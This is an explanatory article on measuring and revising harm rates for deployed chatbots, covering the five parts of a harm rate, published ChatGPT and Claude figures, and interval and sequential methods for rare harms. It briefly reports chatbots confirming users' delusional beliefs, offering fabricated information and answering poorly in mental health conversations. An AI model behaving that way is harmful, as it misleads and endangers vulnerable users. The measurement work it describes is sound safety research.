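# Revising estimated harm rates for deployed AI models as evaluation samples grow

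## What a harm rate measures and how a published figure can change

A harm rate is the share of an AI model's messages, conversations or users that show a defined harm or failure, in a stated population and over a stated period. AI companies, academics and outside testers publish such rates for models already in use. Nearly all of these rates are estimates. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that by July 2025 people were sending about 18 billion messages a week to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which is too many for anyone to read. Instead, a company draws a sample, has a person or a second AI model label each item as harmful or not, and uses the share labelled harmful to estimate the rate for the whole population.

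A company may publish a harm rate for a model and then publish a different one some months later. The model may have got better or worse, or the difference may come from a larger sample, a bug in a script, or a new rule about what counts as harm. To tell these causes apart, a reader needs to know exactly what the first figure measured.

### The five parts of a harm rate

A harm rate has five parts. The *harm* is what the publisher decides to count. The *unit of analysis* is what the denominator counts, such as messages, conversations, or users active in a given week. The *population* is the people and uses from which the sample is drawn, and the *period* is the time the sample covers. The *grader* is the person or model that labels the sample.

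*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, specifies all five. It measured how often conversations had severe "reality distortion potential", meaning that the AI confirmed a user's delusional beliefs or offered fabricated information. The unit was the conversation, the population was consumer use of Claude.ai, and the period was 12 to 19 December 2025. The study covered about 1.5 million conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest. The resulting rate was 0.076%, or about one conversation in 1,300.

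Changing a single part of the measurement can change the rate considerably. The same team also used a wider definition that included moderate cases and two further problems: users handing the AI their moral judgments and users handing it their personal decisions. Under that definition, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in conversations about software development. Only the kind of use differed, since the model, week and grader were the same.

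### What OpenAI counted in October 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) gives much-quoted estimates of how common three kinds of sensitive content were, both by user and by message.

| Content | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% (possible signs) | 0.01% (possible signs) |
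| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit indicators of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators of ideation or intent) |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% (potentially heightened attachment) | 0.03% (potentially heightened attachment) |

Some users fall under more than one heading, so the rows do not add up to a total.

For psychosis or mania the share of users is seven times the share of messages, and nobody need have made a mistake. One such message in a week is enough to put a user into the first count. The second count sets that message against everything that everybody sent. The 18 billion weekly messages came from 700 million users, or about 26 each, and a simple relation ties the two rates together:

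message rate = user rate × (flagged messages per flagged user ÷ messages per user)

Putting in 0.01%, 0.07% and 26 gives a little under four flagged messages a week for each flagged user. This estimate is rough because the message count dates from July and a rate rounded to 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, which alone could put the answer anywhere from about two messages to nearly six. The user rate is more useful for planning crisis support, which depends on how many people are in trouble, and the message rate is more useful for estimating how much traffic needs careful handling.

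The unit also limits what a grader can notice. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that signs of risk can be spread across separate conversations, so that a later request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know about the earlier one. A grader who sees one message at a time will miss such a case however large the sample is.

The two figures in the suicide row also use different definitions. For users, OpenAI counted only explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. For messages, it also counted implicit indicators and included ideation, which covers thoughts of suicide without any plan. The threefold gap between 0.15% and 0.05% therefore reflects a difference in which harms were counted as well as the change from users to messages. Under the broader definition, the user rate would be at least 0.15% and quite possibly well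 above it, but OpenAI did not publish that rate. The Star (2025), a Kenyan newspaper, applied the narrower definition to both figures when it reported the next day that explicit indicators of suicidal intent appeared in 0.15% of weekly users and 0.05% of messages.

All the rates in the table describe what users wrote, not how often ChatGPT answered badly. OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of responses falling short of its standards by 65% in challenging mental health conversations, but it did not give the rate before or after the update. The absolute scores it published come from challenge sets, which are test prompts chosen because they tend to cause failures, so they do not describe ordinary use.

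Other writers have since used the October figures without the missing detail. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper about psychotic symptoms linked to chatbots, converts the 0.07% to roughly 560,000 people out of 800 million weekly users, with the caveat that the figure does not show whether these people had psychosis or delusions associated with the AI. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) applies the 0.15% to users of other companies' chatbots. Its estimates cover 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI's share of chatbot users fell from around 80% to around 60%, so any error from applying the rate to other chatbots affects the later months more.

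The population is a little uncertain even for ChatGPT. When Chatterji and colleagues sampled messages for their study of everyday use, they excluded deleted conversations and messages from users who were logged out, had opted out of having their messages used for training, or had given their age as under 18. OpenAI did not say whether its October estimates leave out the same data. If they do, the suicide figures exclude most teenagers.

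### Sampling error and systematic error

An estimate can differ from the true rate because of chance in which users are sampled. Statisticians call this sampling error. Suppose 0.15% of users show some harm. A random sample of 10,000 users will contain 15 of them on average, but will typically be off by about four, or roughly a quarter of the expected count. A random sample of a million will contain 1,500 on average and will typically be off by about 39, or less than 3%, so a sample 100 times larger has a relative error ten times smaller.

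Publishers usually express sampling error as a confidence interval, a range computed by a method that captures the true rate in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. The statistician Jerzy Neyman, who introduced these intervals in the 1930s, stressed that the percentage describes a long run of intervals computed from valid models, not any single interval, as *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* recounts. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies covering more than 15,000 students, researchers and professionals, and found that they often misread an interval as a range in which the true value probably lies.

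Their definition of a valid interval begins "In the absence of bias", and for harm rates that condition probably causes more trouble than the misreading does. Bias, or systematic error, skews every sample in the same direction. A sample may leave out some kinds of user, or a grader may keep missing some kinds of harm. Collecting more data of the same sort fixes neither problem. It narrows the interval around the wrong number, which makes the result look more trustworthy than it is.

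A large sample can still give a wrong estimate, as a standard example from vaccine surveys shows. In 2021, a survey run through Facebook gathered about 250,000 responses a week on whether American adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. By May its estimate was 17 percentage points too high, while a panel of about 1,000 people gave reliable results, according to *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021).

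In the Claude study, Sharma and colleagues counted conversations with the potential to distort a user's view of reality and, separately, those with signs that this had happened, for instance because the user had acted on a false belief. They found such signs in 0.048% of conversations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.045% to 0.052%. The interval is narrow because the sample contained 1.5 million conversations. But when the team checked the screening step, it kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations and missed the rest. If it missed cases of actual distortion at the same rate, the true figure would be at least 0.053%, which is above the top of the interval. Transcripts also can't show how many people acted on bad guidance, regretted it and never returned to the chat to say so. Sharma and colleagues describe their estimates as a likely lower bound.

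AI graders make this kind of error hard to avoid. *The Measurement Revolution?*, a 2026 paper on AI as a research instrument, warns that mistakes in AI-made labels tend to be systematic and to carry into the final estimate. It therefore rejects simply substituting such labels for the thing a researcher wants to measure.

OpenAI published its October prevalence figures without an uncertainty interval or a sample size. Sampling error may well have been its smallest concern, since it had hundreds of millions of users to draw on. It did say that these conversations are so rare that small differences in how it measures them can change the result considerably.

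### Four reasons a published number changes

When OpenAI released the figures, it said they "may change materially" because it was still refining its taxonomies (the written guides that define each kind of sensitive conversation), its measurement methods were still maturing, and its users' behaviour would change. It added that later measurements might not be directly comparable with earlier ones. It did not list more data or mistakes as reasons, though either can also change a published rate.

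The *Revisions and Corrections Policy* (2026) of Britain's Department for Culture, Media and Sport distinguishes scheduled revisions, which follow from new data or a better method, from corrections, which follow from errors. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also asks its statisticians to consider recalculating earlier periods when a definition or method changes. For harm rates, changes due to new data are worth separating from changes due to new methods, because more data make the estimate of the same rate more precise, whereas a new definition changes what the rate measures.

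A company might grade 20,000 conversations from March, find 30 harmful ones and publish a rate of 0.15%. If it then grades another 80,000 from the same month in the same way and finds 90 more, the combined rate is 120 in 100,000, or 0.12%. This is an *update*, a revision that adds data and keeps the method. The first figure was a reasonable estimate from a smaller sample.

In May an engineer notices that 5,000 of the 100,000 conversations, including 40 of the harmful ones, came from company staff who were trying to provoke failures. Without the staff conversations, the rate is 80 in 95,000, or about 0.08%. The company publishes a *correction*, because the earlier figures should never have mixed staff tests with customers' use.

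Then the company decides to count implicit as well as explicit content. It regrades the 95,000 March conversations under the new rule and finds 190 harmful ones, which makes the March rate 0.20%. This is a *restatement*, which means applying a new definition, grader or method to an earlier period. The rate has more than doubled even though the conversations are the same and nobody has made a mistake.

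OpenAI did something close to this in October 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to the model's safety document, introduced two challenge sets, on emotional reliance and mental health. OpenAI ran both on the October model and, retrospectively, on the August one. On mental health, 27.3% of the August model's answers were acceptable, compared with 92.6% of the October model's. This was not quite a restatement, because there was no older August score to replace, but the rerun provided a score to compare with October's.

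The last reason is *drift*, a real change in the harm rate over time. In June the imaginary company releases a new model, grades 95,000 fresh conversations under its current definition and finds 95 harmful ones, or 0.10%. That is half the restated March rate, a difference much too large to be due to chance, but the March figure is still correct for March.

A harm rate can drift without a new model when the uses or the users change. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports from OpenAI's data that writing fell from 34% to 21% of requests after July 2024 and that practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1%. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes a user base that is becoming more global and more diverse. Suppose a harm turns up in 8% of conversations about relationships and 1% of all others. If conversations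 about relationships grow from 5% to 10% of all use, the overall rate rises from 1.35% to 1.7% even though the model behaves as before.

It can be hard to tell from real data whether drift has happened. Sharma and colleagues also looked at conversations on which Claude users had submitted feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose during that period, especially after May 2025, at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The team did not attribute the rise to the new models. People choose whether to send feedback, and if more users in difficulty had started sending it, the rate in the feedback would have risen even if the rate in ordinary use had not changed.

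## What a fixed sample can show about a rare harm

Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot gives one kind of dangerous advice. It grades conversations drawn at random from a month of ordinary use, counting each one that contains the advice as a failure. It finds no failures in the first 1,000 conversations, 3 in the first 10,000, and 41 in the first 100,000.

The observed rate has risen from 0% to 0.03% to 0.041%, but the chatbot has not necessarily become worse. If the true rate was 0.041% all month, a sample of 1,000 conversations would contain no failures about two times in three, and a sample of 10,000 would contain about four on average. All three results are consistent with that rate, but they differ in the range of other rates they are also consistent with. That range is easy to calculate if the grader makes no mistakes and the conversations are independent of one another.

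### No failures in 1,000 conversations

If a share p of all conversations are failures, one conversation drawn at random is harmless with probability 1 − p, and n independent ones are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of 1,000 harmless conversations in a row is about 1 in 23,000, so a rate that high is hard to believe after a clean sample. At 0.1% the chance is 37%, so a clean sample does little to exclude it. By convention, statisticians draw the line at the rate where a clean sample has a 5% chance:

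(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a sample of 1,000 conversations contains no instances of a harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/1,000, or 0.3%, on the harm's rate at the 95% confidence level.

The numerator changes with the confidence level, to 2.3 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends this general form for small early trials of medical treatments, where 95% may not be the right level. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a service for estimating how many records in a collection match a description, uses the 90% version when a sample contains no matches. Otherwise the reported range would run from zero to zero, which no sample can justify.

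The bound is easy to mistake for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a long-standing example from drug safety. Specialists use the rule of three to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that nobody saw in the trials. Under regulatory guidance, they also use it to assign a frequency to some side effects that people report only after the drug goes on sale. This second use can make a side effect look more common than it is. If a side effect was absent from trials of 1,500 people, its upper bound is 1 in 500, even if its real frequency is 1 in 50,000. Likewise, judging by the later data, reporting "0 in 1,000" as "an estimated 0.3%" would overstate the chatbot's rate about sevenfold.

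Inverting the rule gives the smallest sample that can support a claim. Showing that a rate is below 1% takes 299 clean conversations, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of laser-based object detection, uses the same formula and stresses that the resulting sample size is a minimum, because any failure raises the number needed. With one failure, the 0.1% claim needs about 4,700 conversations.

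*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to tests in which people try to provoke harmful answers. AdvBench, a public set of prompts for such tests, has 520. By the rule of three, a model that fails on none of them has a failure rate below about 0.6% on prompts of that kind. AdvBench is a challenge set, so this figure does not directly measure the failure rate in ordinary use.

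Kaur also calculates how strongly a clean result should count as evidence, for example when testing whether a new model has half the failure rate of an old one. If the two candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run of 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, which is strong evidence. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, which is hardly evidence, so a company learns less from a clean run when the harm is rarer. A single failure can also be evidence for the lower rate. At 1%, a tester would expect about five failures in 520 prompts, so finding just one suggests the rate is lower. For rates below roughly 1 in 750, one failure is more informative than a clean run.

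### Four ways to compute an interval

Once the sample contains failures, it can also give a lower bound above zero for the harm rate, so the company needs a two-sided interval. Four methods for calculating one are common. Below, x is the number of failures, n is the sample size, p̂ = x/n is the observed rate, and z = 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence.

The Wald interval is the textbook formula:

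p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The formula approximates the distribution of the observed rate, p̂, with a bell curve. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended this approach for tests of language models. The square root in the formula uses p̂ to estimate how much the observed rate varies from sample to sample. With no failures, p̂ and the square root are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) made this one of its main objections to the formula. In the chatbot example, at a true rate of 0.041%, about 66% of samples of 1,000 would give this interval, which excludes the true rate.

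The Wilson interval also uses a bell curve but computes the spread from each candidate rate instead of from the observed one. A rate belongs in the interval if the observed rate lies within z standard errors of it. Solving for the two ends gives

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With no failures, the upper end is z²/(n + z²), or about 3.8/n.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, also called the exact interval, does without the bell curve. Its upper end is the rate at which x or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower end is the rate at which x or more failures would have a 2.5% chance. Software finds both from the beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. If B(q; a, b) is the point below which a share q of the curve with parameters a and b lies, the ends are

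B(0.025; x, n − x + 1) and B(0.975; x + 1, n − x)

When x is zero the lower end is simply 0.

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian, which means that it starts from a prior, a distribution describing what is believable before any data arrive, and revises it in the light of the sample. The Jeffreys prior is the beta distribution with both parameters equal to ½. After x failures in n conversations the parameters become x + ½ and n − x + ½, and the interval is the middle 95% of that curve:

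B(0.025; x + ½, n − x + ½) and B(0.975; x + ½, n − x + ½)

Here too, the usual practice is to set the lower end to 0 when there are no failures.

For the chatbot, the four methods give these 95% intervals:

| Method | 0 in 1,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 41 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | −0.004% to 0.064% | 0.028% to 0.054% |
| Wilson | 0% to 0.383% | 0.010% to 0.088% | 0.030% to 0.056% |
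| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 0.368% | 0.006% to 0.088% | 0.029% to 0.056% |
| Jeffreys | 0% to 0.251% | 0.008% to 0.080% | 0.030% to 0.055% |

With 41 failures, the choice of method hardly matters. With 3, the Wald interval includes impossible negative rates, and its upper end is well below those of the other intervals. With no failures, the methods disagree badly, and even the three sensible ones give upper ends ranging from 0.25% to 0.38%.

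Part of that range comes from convention. The Clopper-Pearson interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% at the top, so the same data give 0.37% with the first and 0.3% with the second. Two companies with identical clean samples could publish either figure, so a bound needs a note saying whether it is one-sided. The Jeffreys figure is low because its prior puts a lot of weight on rates near zero, and a sample without failures does little to counter that. A prior that treats every rate as equally likely would give 0.37%.

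### How often the intervals contain the true rate

A method's coverage is how often its intervals contain the true rate. To measure it, researchers choose a true rate, simulate many samples and calculate the share of the resulting intervals that include that rate. A method for producing 95% intervals should have coverage close to 95%.

Bowyer and colleagues generated 80,000 sets of test results, each with between 3 and 100 questions, from true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian one came much closer to 95% at every size, and they recommend either. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found that the Wald interval did worse when the true rate was near 0 or 1. For a true rate of 95%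 and a sample of 10, it contained the true rate 40% of the time. The formula treats successes and failures alike, so the same holds for a harm that occurs 5% of the time.

A rate of 5% is still very high for this subject. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using the Wald formula with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", but when the harm is rare, their warning applies even to a sample of 10,000, because the formula's reliability depends on the number of failures in the sample. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (Bai and Lam, 2023) shows this with a true rate of one in a million and 100,000 simulated samples at each of several sizes.

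| Sample size | Failures expected | Wald coverage | Wilson coverage | Clopper-Pearson coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 5 | 87.0% | 96.3% | 98.0% |
| 10 million | 10 | 92.6% | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| 30 million | 30 | 93.1% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| 100 million | 100 | 94.5% | 94.9% | 95.5% |

Even with five million observations, the Wald interval missed the true rate 13% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. It does far worse when fewer failures are expected. In *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, McGrath and Burke (2023) calculated that with 600 observations and a true rate of 1 in 1,000, the interval contains the true rate only 45% of the time, because more than half of such samples contain no events.

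The Clopper-Pearson interval has the opposite fault: it is usually too wide. Because failures come in whole numbers, no method can give exactly 95% coverage at every true rate, and Clopper-Pearson uses wider intervals so that coverage never falls below 95%. Bai and Lam recommend it when the stated confidence level has to be a guarantee, and the Wilson interval otherwise. That seems right for harm rates too. A company claiming that a harm is rarer than some limit should use Clopper-Pearson, since an upper bound that is slightly too high does less damage than one that is too low. None of these simulations tested the Jeffreys interval on very rare events, although McGrath and Burke cite a 2001 comparison that recommended it, along with Wilson's, for small samples.

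### How many failures a given precision needs

After 10,000 conversations, the exact interval runs from 0.006% to 0.088%. It is less than a tenth of a percentage point wide, but its top is 14 times its bottom. A company planning crisis support couldn't tell from this sample whether 60 or 880 users in a million needed it.

McGrath and Burke argue that, for rare events, the margin of error only makes sense relative to the rate. A margin of 5 percentage points may be fine for a rate of 10%, but it is useless for a rate of 0.1%. Planning a study around a fixed margin can produce far too small a sample. If the true rate is 1% and the planner chooses a margin of 4 points, the standard formula gives a sample size of 24. Most samples of that size contain no events, and the Wald interval contains the true rate only 21% of the time.

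To get the relative margin, which can be called d, divide the Wald margin by the rate:

d = z√(p(1 − p)/n) / p = z√((1 − p)/np)

For a rare harm 1 − p is practically 1, and np is the number of failures the sample should contain, k. So d ≈ z/√k, which rearranges to

k ≈ (z/d)²

A margin of ±50% therefore requires (1.96/0.5)², or about 15 failures, and a margin of ±10% requires (1.96/0.1)², or about 384. These counts are the same for every rare harm, but the rarer the harm, the more conversations the company must grade to find that many failures.

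| Relative margin | Failures needed | Conversations at 1 in 1,000 | Conversations at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±50% | 15 | 15,400 | 154,000 |
| ±30% | 43 | 43,000 | 427,000 |
| ±20% | 96 | 96,000 | 960,000 |
| ±10% | 384 | 384,000 | 3.84 million |

With 41 failures, the chatbot company has a margin of about ±31%. Getting to ±10% at the same failure rate would take around 940,000 conversations, more than nine times what it has graded so far. The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations put the rate of actual reality distortion at 0.048%, or roughly 720 cases. For that many cases, the formula gives a margin of ±7%, which matches the published interval.

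Sample size alone is a poor guide to how precise an estimated rate is, as two examples from McGrath and Burke show. In a trial of a COVID-19 vaccine, 8 of 21,720 vaccinated people caught the disease after their second dose, which gives a margin of error of ±69%. In 2021, commercial jets had 23 accidents in 21.6 million departures. That rate is more than 300 times lower, but its margin is smaller, at ±40%, because it is based on 23 events rather than 8.

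The figures at the top of the table are slightly optimistic because intervals for small counts are lopsided. The exact interval for 15 failures runs from 44% below the observed rate to 65% above it. The required sample size also depends on the method used to compute the interval. For a margin of ±40% at a rate of 1 in 10,000, McGrath and Burke calculate that it takes about 250,000 observations with the Wilson interval and 340,000 with Clopper-Pearson.

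They recommend aiming for a margin between ±10% and ±50%, and find that the four methods they compared perform about equally well in this range. They tested Agresti-Coull, a simplified relative of Wilson's interval, in place of Jeffreys. They think this result greatly weakens the usual criticism of Wald. That is fair when an evaluator already has a few dozen failures. But a company often has to report on a rare harm when it has found only two or three failures, or none, and the Wald formula breaks down in those cases. The Wilson interval is just as easy to compute, so there is little reason to keep using Wald.

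Choosing the sample size requires a guess at the rate that the sample is supposed to measure. A company that expects 1 in 1,000 and grades 15,400 conversations will find only one or two failures if the true rate is 1 in 10,000. McGrath and Burke suggest using past experience to get at least the order of magnitude right. Bai and Lam examine a different plan, sampling until a set number of failures has turned up, which fixes the precision in advance but not the sample size. Exact intervals designed for that plan had 95% coverage in their simulations, even when sampling stopped after five failures. The target has to be set before sampling starts, because a company that keeps checking its results and stops when they look favorable loses the guarantee.

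### Several conversations from one user

So far each conversation has counted as separate evidence. Suppose instead that the company picked 10,000 users and graded ten conversations from each. It would still have 100,000 conversations, but the first few from each user would partly predict the rest. Someone in a mental health crisis may have several alarming conversations in a week, while someone who uses the chatbot for spreadsheets will probably have none.

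Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which this kind of grouping increases the variance of an estimate. With m conversations from each user, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

where r is the correlation between conversations from the same user. If r is 0, grouping costs nothing. If r is 1, all of a user's conversations have the same result, the design effect is m, and the sample is worth no more than one conversation per user. Dividing the number of conversations by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

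With ten conversations per user and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The company's 100,000 conversations carry about as much information as 53,000 independent ones. The observed rate is still 0.041%, but the Wilson interval widens from 0.030%–0.056% to 0.027%–0.062%.

For a rare harm, the correlation r between conversations from the same user is almost equal to the chance that a second conversation is a failure, given that the first one was. A correlation of 0.1 therefore means about a 10% chance of another failure, compared with 0.041% for a conversation picked at random. That is plausible for harms that depend on the user's state of mind, but much less plausible for a random glitch, where the second conversation would be about as safe as anyone else's.

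Ignoring the grouping can make an otherwise sound interval unreliable. Anglin simulated between 5 and 50 people with about 30 texts each, a true rate of 90% and a correlation of about 0.11. An interval that treated the texts as independent covered the true rate only about 65% of the time. Using the effective sample size corrected most of this shortfall in coverage. A further adjustment for the number of people helps when there are few of them. With 20 people, it raised coverage from 93.0% to 94.7%.

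Tests that use prepared questions have the same problem when several questions share a source. In a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, was three times what the simple formula gave. That means a design effect of nine, so nine questions carried about as much information as one independent question. Miller corrects for this by computing the standard error from the groups of questions. This works with many groups, but Bowyer and colleagues found that in small samples the resulting intervals still miss the true value too often.

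The adjustment is harder when a sample contains no failures, because the company can't use it to estimate how failures cluster. It has to use a value of r from a similar harm or count users instead of conversations. If its first 1,000 conversations came from 100 users, it can safely say that none of the 100 users showed the harm in the graded conversations. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the share of such users is then 3%, ten times the bound for 1,000 independent conversations.

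How much grouping matters depends on how the company draws its sample. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 100,000 conversations picked at random would include few people more than once. Grouping becomes a problem when a company selects users and reads everything they wrote, when a product has only a few customers, or when testers try many versions of one prompt. The formula also assumes that users contribute similar numbers of conversations. Using the average is a reasonable approximation if those numbers vary a little, but it understates the loss if a handful of heavy users supply much of the sample.

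When the budget for grading is fixed, it is better to sample more people and take fewer conversations from each. Anglin gives an example with 400 texts, a correlation of 0.1 between texts from the same person, and a true rate of 90%. The margin of error is 4.3 percentage points with ten texts per person and 9.3 with fifty. Taking one conversation from each user avoids this correlation, but it gives an occasional user the same influence as a heavy user, so the company would have to weight the results to estimate the rate per conversation.

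## Updating the estimate while data keep arriving

A company that grades conversations every week gets a new estimate each time, and it has to decide when to stop grading, what to publish and whether the latest batch agrees with the last published figure. The intervals described so far apply when the company fixes the sample size in advance and analyzes the sample only once. If it analyzes the data repeatedly as they arrive, it needs either wider intervals or a different kind of interval.

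### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose a company wants to claim that a harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, but the true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000. Finding no failures in 2,995 conversations would support the claim at 95% confidence. If a failure turns up, the company keeps grading. One failure in about 4,700 conversations would also support the claim, as would two in 6,300, three in 7,800 or four in 9,200. Each of these five checks alone has a 5% chance of supporting the false claim, but the chance that at least one of them does is about 12%.

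Statisticians use the term optional stopping for deciding when to stop collecting data based on the results so far. *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives figures that Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 for a 5% test repeated at equal steps as data accumulate. The chance of at least one false alarm is 14.2% after five looks, 37.4% after 100 and 53.0% after 1,000. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (Ludbrook, 2003) gives 19.4% for ten looks. A 95% interval contains exactly the values that a matching 5% test does not reject, so these are also the chances that at least one interval in the series misses the true value.

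Armitage's figures are for measurements that follow a bell curve. Repeated testing inflates the false alarm rate less for counts of successes and failures, because very small samples can rarely give a significant result. In Ludbrook's table, testing such counts after each of 100 observations gives a false alarm 22.7% of the time, which is still more than four times the intended 5%.

A publisher that recalculates its interval as data arrive can also contradict its earlier estimates. Pace and Salvan's *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences* (2020) simulated samples that grew from 100 to 4,000 observations, with true rates of 50%, 70% and 90%. The 95% interval missed the true rate at some point in about 42% of runs. In 12%, two intervals from the same run did not overlap, even though the true rate never changed and the later sample contained the earlier one.

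### Planning the looks in advance

If a company knows how many times it will look at the data, it can use a stricter threshold at each look. Klim McPherson, a student of Armitage's, published a short table of these thresholds in 1974. For ten looks, testing at 1.07% each time keeps the overall error rate at 5%, as Gluud and Thorlund (2025) recount in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. The matching interval has a confidence level of 98.93%. For 41 failures in 100,000 conversations, it runs from about 0.026% to 0.060%, which is only about 30% wider than the ordinary exact interval of 0.029% to 0.056%.

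Some looks can be stricter than others. A medical trial often uses very strict thresholds early and keeps most of its 5% error allowance for the final analysis. That suits harm monitoring badly, because a company that reports every quarter has no final analysis and readers will rely on the first report as much as the tenth. Alpha spending is a more flexible method that fixes how quickly the error allowance may be used up but lets the dates of the looks change. *Sequential Analysis* stresses that the timing of the looks must still not depend on the results.

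Medical researchers disagree about whether evidence that accumulates across studies needs the same correction. Gluud and Thorlund argue that it does, since reviewers who keep updating a meta-analysis can over-interpret an early trend. In 2017 an expert panel at Cochrane, a leading publisher of medical reviews, advised against their preferred correction, though Cochrane has since softened its opposition slightly in its handbook. The case for some correction seems strong for harm rates, because the company that decides when to stop sampling often benefits from a low figure.

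### Confidence sequences

A company that has no fixed schedule, or expects to go on measuring indefinitely, can use a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true rate together with a stated probability. If Cₙ is the interval after n conversations and δ is the allowed error, usually 5%, the requirement is

P(p lies in Cₙ for every n) ≥ 1 − δ

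A confidence sequence gives an interval at each sample size, with a stated probability, such as 95%, that all of them contain the true harm rate. An ordinary confidence interval has its guarantee only at one sample size chosen beforehand. With a confidence sequence, a company can therefore check the estimate after every conversation and stop for any reason.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a simple construction, in a paper about testing explanations of how neural networks work. It starts with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray from its true value. After n conversations, the chance that the observed rate is off by b or more is at most 2e^(−2nb²). Setting this equal to an error allowance δₙ and solving for b gives the half-width

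bₙ = √(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n)

The next step is to divide the total allowance among all possible sample sizes:

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, these allowances add up to δ. The chance of at least one miss in the whole series cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it is at most δ.

The construction is valid, but its intervals are too wide to be useful for rare harms. At 100,000 conversations, the allowance δₙ is about 3 in a trillion and the half-width is 1.17 percentage points. With an observed rate of 0.041%, the interval runs from 0% to 1.2%, so its upper end is about 30 times the estimate.

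Even if the company used the whole 5% allowance on this one look instead of spreading it so thinly, Hoeffding's inequality would give a half-width of 0.43 points, ten times the observed rate. The inequality has to hold for every possible rate, including 50%, where results vary most. The typical sampling error at 0.041% is about 25 times smaller, but the formula does not adjust for this. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) uses the allowance more efficiently, but its margin above the observed rate would still be 0.57 points at this sample size.

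### A confidence sequence for rare harms

A better method dates back to the statistician Herbert Robbins, around 1970. It compares each candidate rate p with a mixture of all possible rates, weighted by a curve that the company chooses in advance. Take the Jeffreys prior as the weights. After x failures in n conversations, the ratio of the data's probability under the mixture to their probability under p is

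R(p) = beta(x + ½, n − x + ½) / (π pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ)

where beta(a, b) is the beta function, which most statistical software can compute. The confidence sequence keeps every rate for which R(p) is at most 20 and drops the rest.

Pace and Salvan give Robbins' short proof that this works. If p is the true rate, every possible run of results that ends when R(p) first reaches 20 is at least 20 times as probable under the mixture as under p. No two of these runs can both occur, so their probabilities under the mixture add up to at most 1, and their probabilities under p add up to at most 1/20. The true rate therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being dropped, however long the company keeps collecting data.

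For 41 failures in 100,000 conversations, R is 0.0025 at a candidate rate of 0.041%, so the data are much more probable at that rate than under the mixture. At a candidate rate of 0.1%, R is about 14 million. R equals 20 at 0.0195% and 0.0744%, which are the ends of the interval.

| Method | 0 in 1,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 41 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact interval, one planned look | 0% to 0.37% | 0.006% to 0.088% | 0.029% to 0.056% |
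| Beta-binomial confidence sequence | 0% to 0.70% | 0.001% to 0.158% | 0.019% to 0.074% |
| Simple confidence sequence | 0% to 9.5% | 0% to 3.4% | 0% to 1.2% |

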